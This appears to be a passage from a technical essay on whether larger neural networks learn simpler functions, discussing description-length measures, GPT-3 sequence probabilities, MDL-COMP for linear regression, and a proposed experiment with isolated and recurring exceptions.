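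One could test Wilson's claim by compressing trained networks of different sizes, with the same method and at the same training loss, and comparing the lengths of the model part. Effective dimensionality is only a proxy for that length. Wilson also predicts that effective dimensionality rises with size before the network can fit its training data, and he says that language models often have too few parameters to be past that point. He cites generalization bounds that become tighter as networks grow, but the bounds for Llama 2 models became looser.

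### The probability of simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, gave to integer sequences of varying complexity. They generated the sequences from short arithmetic expressions that use addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest expression that produces it. For sequences of 30 numerical tokens, the probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

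*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that forecast numerical series. For each series, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to a simple continuation and a complex one. Larger models favored the simple continuation more strongly.

These results count the bits needed to encode new sequences using the model, but not the bits needed to describe the model itself. A larger model could save bits on simple sequences because it has learned more about arithmetic. In that case, it would take more bits to describe and have a stronger preference for simple outputs. Simple sequences such as the squares are also common in ordinary text, so some of the effect may come from their frequency.

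Goldblum and colleagues controlled for this by also testing GPT-2 networks with random weights. These networks also gave exponentially higher probabilities to simple sequences of ten binary symbols, though the trained networks had a stronger preference. Some of the preference therefore exists before training. The comparison doesn't show that this part grows with size, which would require testing random networks of several sizes.

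To confirm that larger models compute simpler functions, one would have to count the bits needed to describe the model as well as these savings on the data. When Goldblum and colleagues compress the labels of image and tabular data sets, they add up the bits for the remaining errors, the compressed parameters, and the code for the architecture and decompressor. Comparing this total across network sizes would show whether a larger model saves more bits on the data than its extra parameters add. The same trade-off gave 45 billion parameters as the best size for a 15-trillion-token corpus.

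### Linear models, where the complexity has a formula

For linear regression, one can calculate how a description length changes with the number of parameters. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, study n labels that depend linearly on some of d input features, plus random noise. They encode the labels using ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large coefficients, with a separate penalty for each independent direction in the inputs. Their measure, MDL-COMP, adds two terms and divides by n. One is the redundancy relative to the true source, and the other is the length of a description of the penalties. With the best choice of penalties, the sum is

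MDL-COMP = (1/2n) Σ log₂(ρ_i + σ²/w_i²),

where the sum has as many terms as the smaller of n and d. Here ρ_i measures how much the inputs vary in direction i, w_i is the size of the true coefficient in that direction, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

If d is smaller than n, each new feature adds a term to the sum, so the complexity grows in proportion to d. If d is larger than n, the number of terms stays at n, and more features make each term larger. For independent Gaussian inputs, ρ_i is then roughly d, so the complexity grows as the logarithm of d. The table shows rough values in bits per label for 200 labels and a noise variance of 1, assuming true coefficients of total length 1, spread evenly over all directions.

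| Features | Redundancy | Describing the penalties | MDL-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 4.32 | 4.82 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 5.32 |

Going from 50 to 100 features doubles the complexity, while going from 400 to 800 adds about 10%. In this approximation, all of the later growth comes from describing the penalties, and the redundancy stays constant.

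The result supports the claim that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, since complexity also depends on the inputs, the true coefficients and the noise. But MDL-COMP kept rising with d in the simulations, so the result doesn't support the claim that larger models are simpler. A related upper bound for kernel methods that approximate very wide neural networks depends on the number of layers only through the ratio of signal to noise, so adding layers doesn't by itself raise the bound.

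Of the earlier counts, MDL-COMP is most similar to the excess over test loss. It compares a code with the true source, so it doesn't count the noise in the labels, which represents isolated exceptions here. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether storing such exceptions makes a large model complex.

In simulations by Dwivedi and colleagues, ordinary least squares, which has no penalty and fits the noise in every label once d exceeds n, showed double descent. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty had lower test error than least squares and showed no second descent. Its error fell until the model had the true number of features, then rose. In these linear models, a larger model past the threshold outperforms only other models that have stored all the noise. This weakens the argument that double descent shows larger models are simpler, although linear models may not be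 a reliable guide to deep networks.

### A test that holds the data fixed

One experiment could test most of these claims by training networks of several sizes on the same labels in the same order, with a known mixture of exceptions. Suppose there are 1 million labels, and a rule predicts 990,000 of them correctly. Another 5,000 are isolated exceptions, each on an input that never appears again. The last 5,000 come from 500 recurring exceptions, each appearing ten times. New data have the same makeup, with the same 500 recurring exceptions and 5,000 new isolated ones.

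The table shows the expected code lengths, in thousands of bits, for learners that start with the rule and know how common exceptions are. A network that had to find the rule first would need more bits in every column.

| What the final network stores | Prequential total | Regret | Excess over test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule | 80.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule and the recurring exceptions | 49.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
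| The rule and every exception | 49.2 | 49.2 | 3.8 |

Storing the recurring exceptions shortens the prequential total by almost 32,000 bits and adds only 3,800 bits to the excess, or 7.6 bits for each of the 500 exceptions. Storing the isolated exceptions changes neither the total nor the excess, but it raises the regret by 45,400 bits. The regret minus the excess therefore measures only what a network has stored about isolated exceptions. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a network of 1 million parameters could hold about 3.6 million bits, more than 70 times what the exceptions need, so even the smallest network would have enough room.

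If all the networks train long enough, they may all store everything, as in the TRAP experiments, and would then not differ at the end of training. A better measure would be how many isolated exceptions a network has stored by the time it has stored, say, nine-tenths of the recurring ones, because this doesn't depend on how fast the network learns overall. If the bias weakens with size, larger networks should have stored more of the isolated exceptions by that point.

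A test of whether larger networks find simpler functions also needs data that two functions fit equally well. Suppose the labels break the rule on every input that begins with a particular ten bits, about 1,000 of the million. A network could list these inputs, which takes about 11,000 bits, or learn a second rule of about 10 bits. Both fit the training labels perfectly, but new inputs with the same opening bits would show which one the network had learned. If larger networks learned the second rule more often, that would support Huh and colleagues, Hubinger and Wilson. Compressing each network's trained weights would then show whether the model part was also shorter.

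Existing experiments use parts of this design. TRAP fixes the training recipe, varies the size and separates learnable from unlearnable content. However, it measures memorization instead of total code length, and some of its comparisons use a single training run per configuration. Huang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues controlled how often each task or fact appeared while varying model size. A full version would also have to tune the training settings separately for each size, since tuning mattered at least as much as depth in the ImageNet experiments of Bornschein and colleagues.
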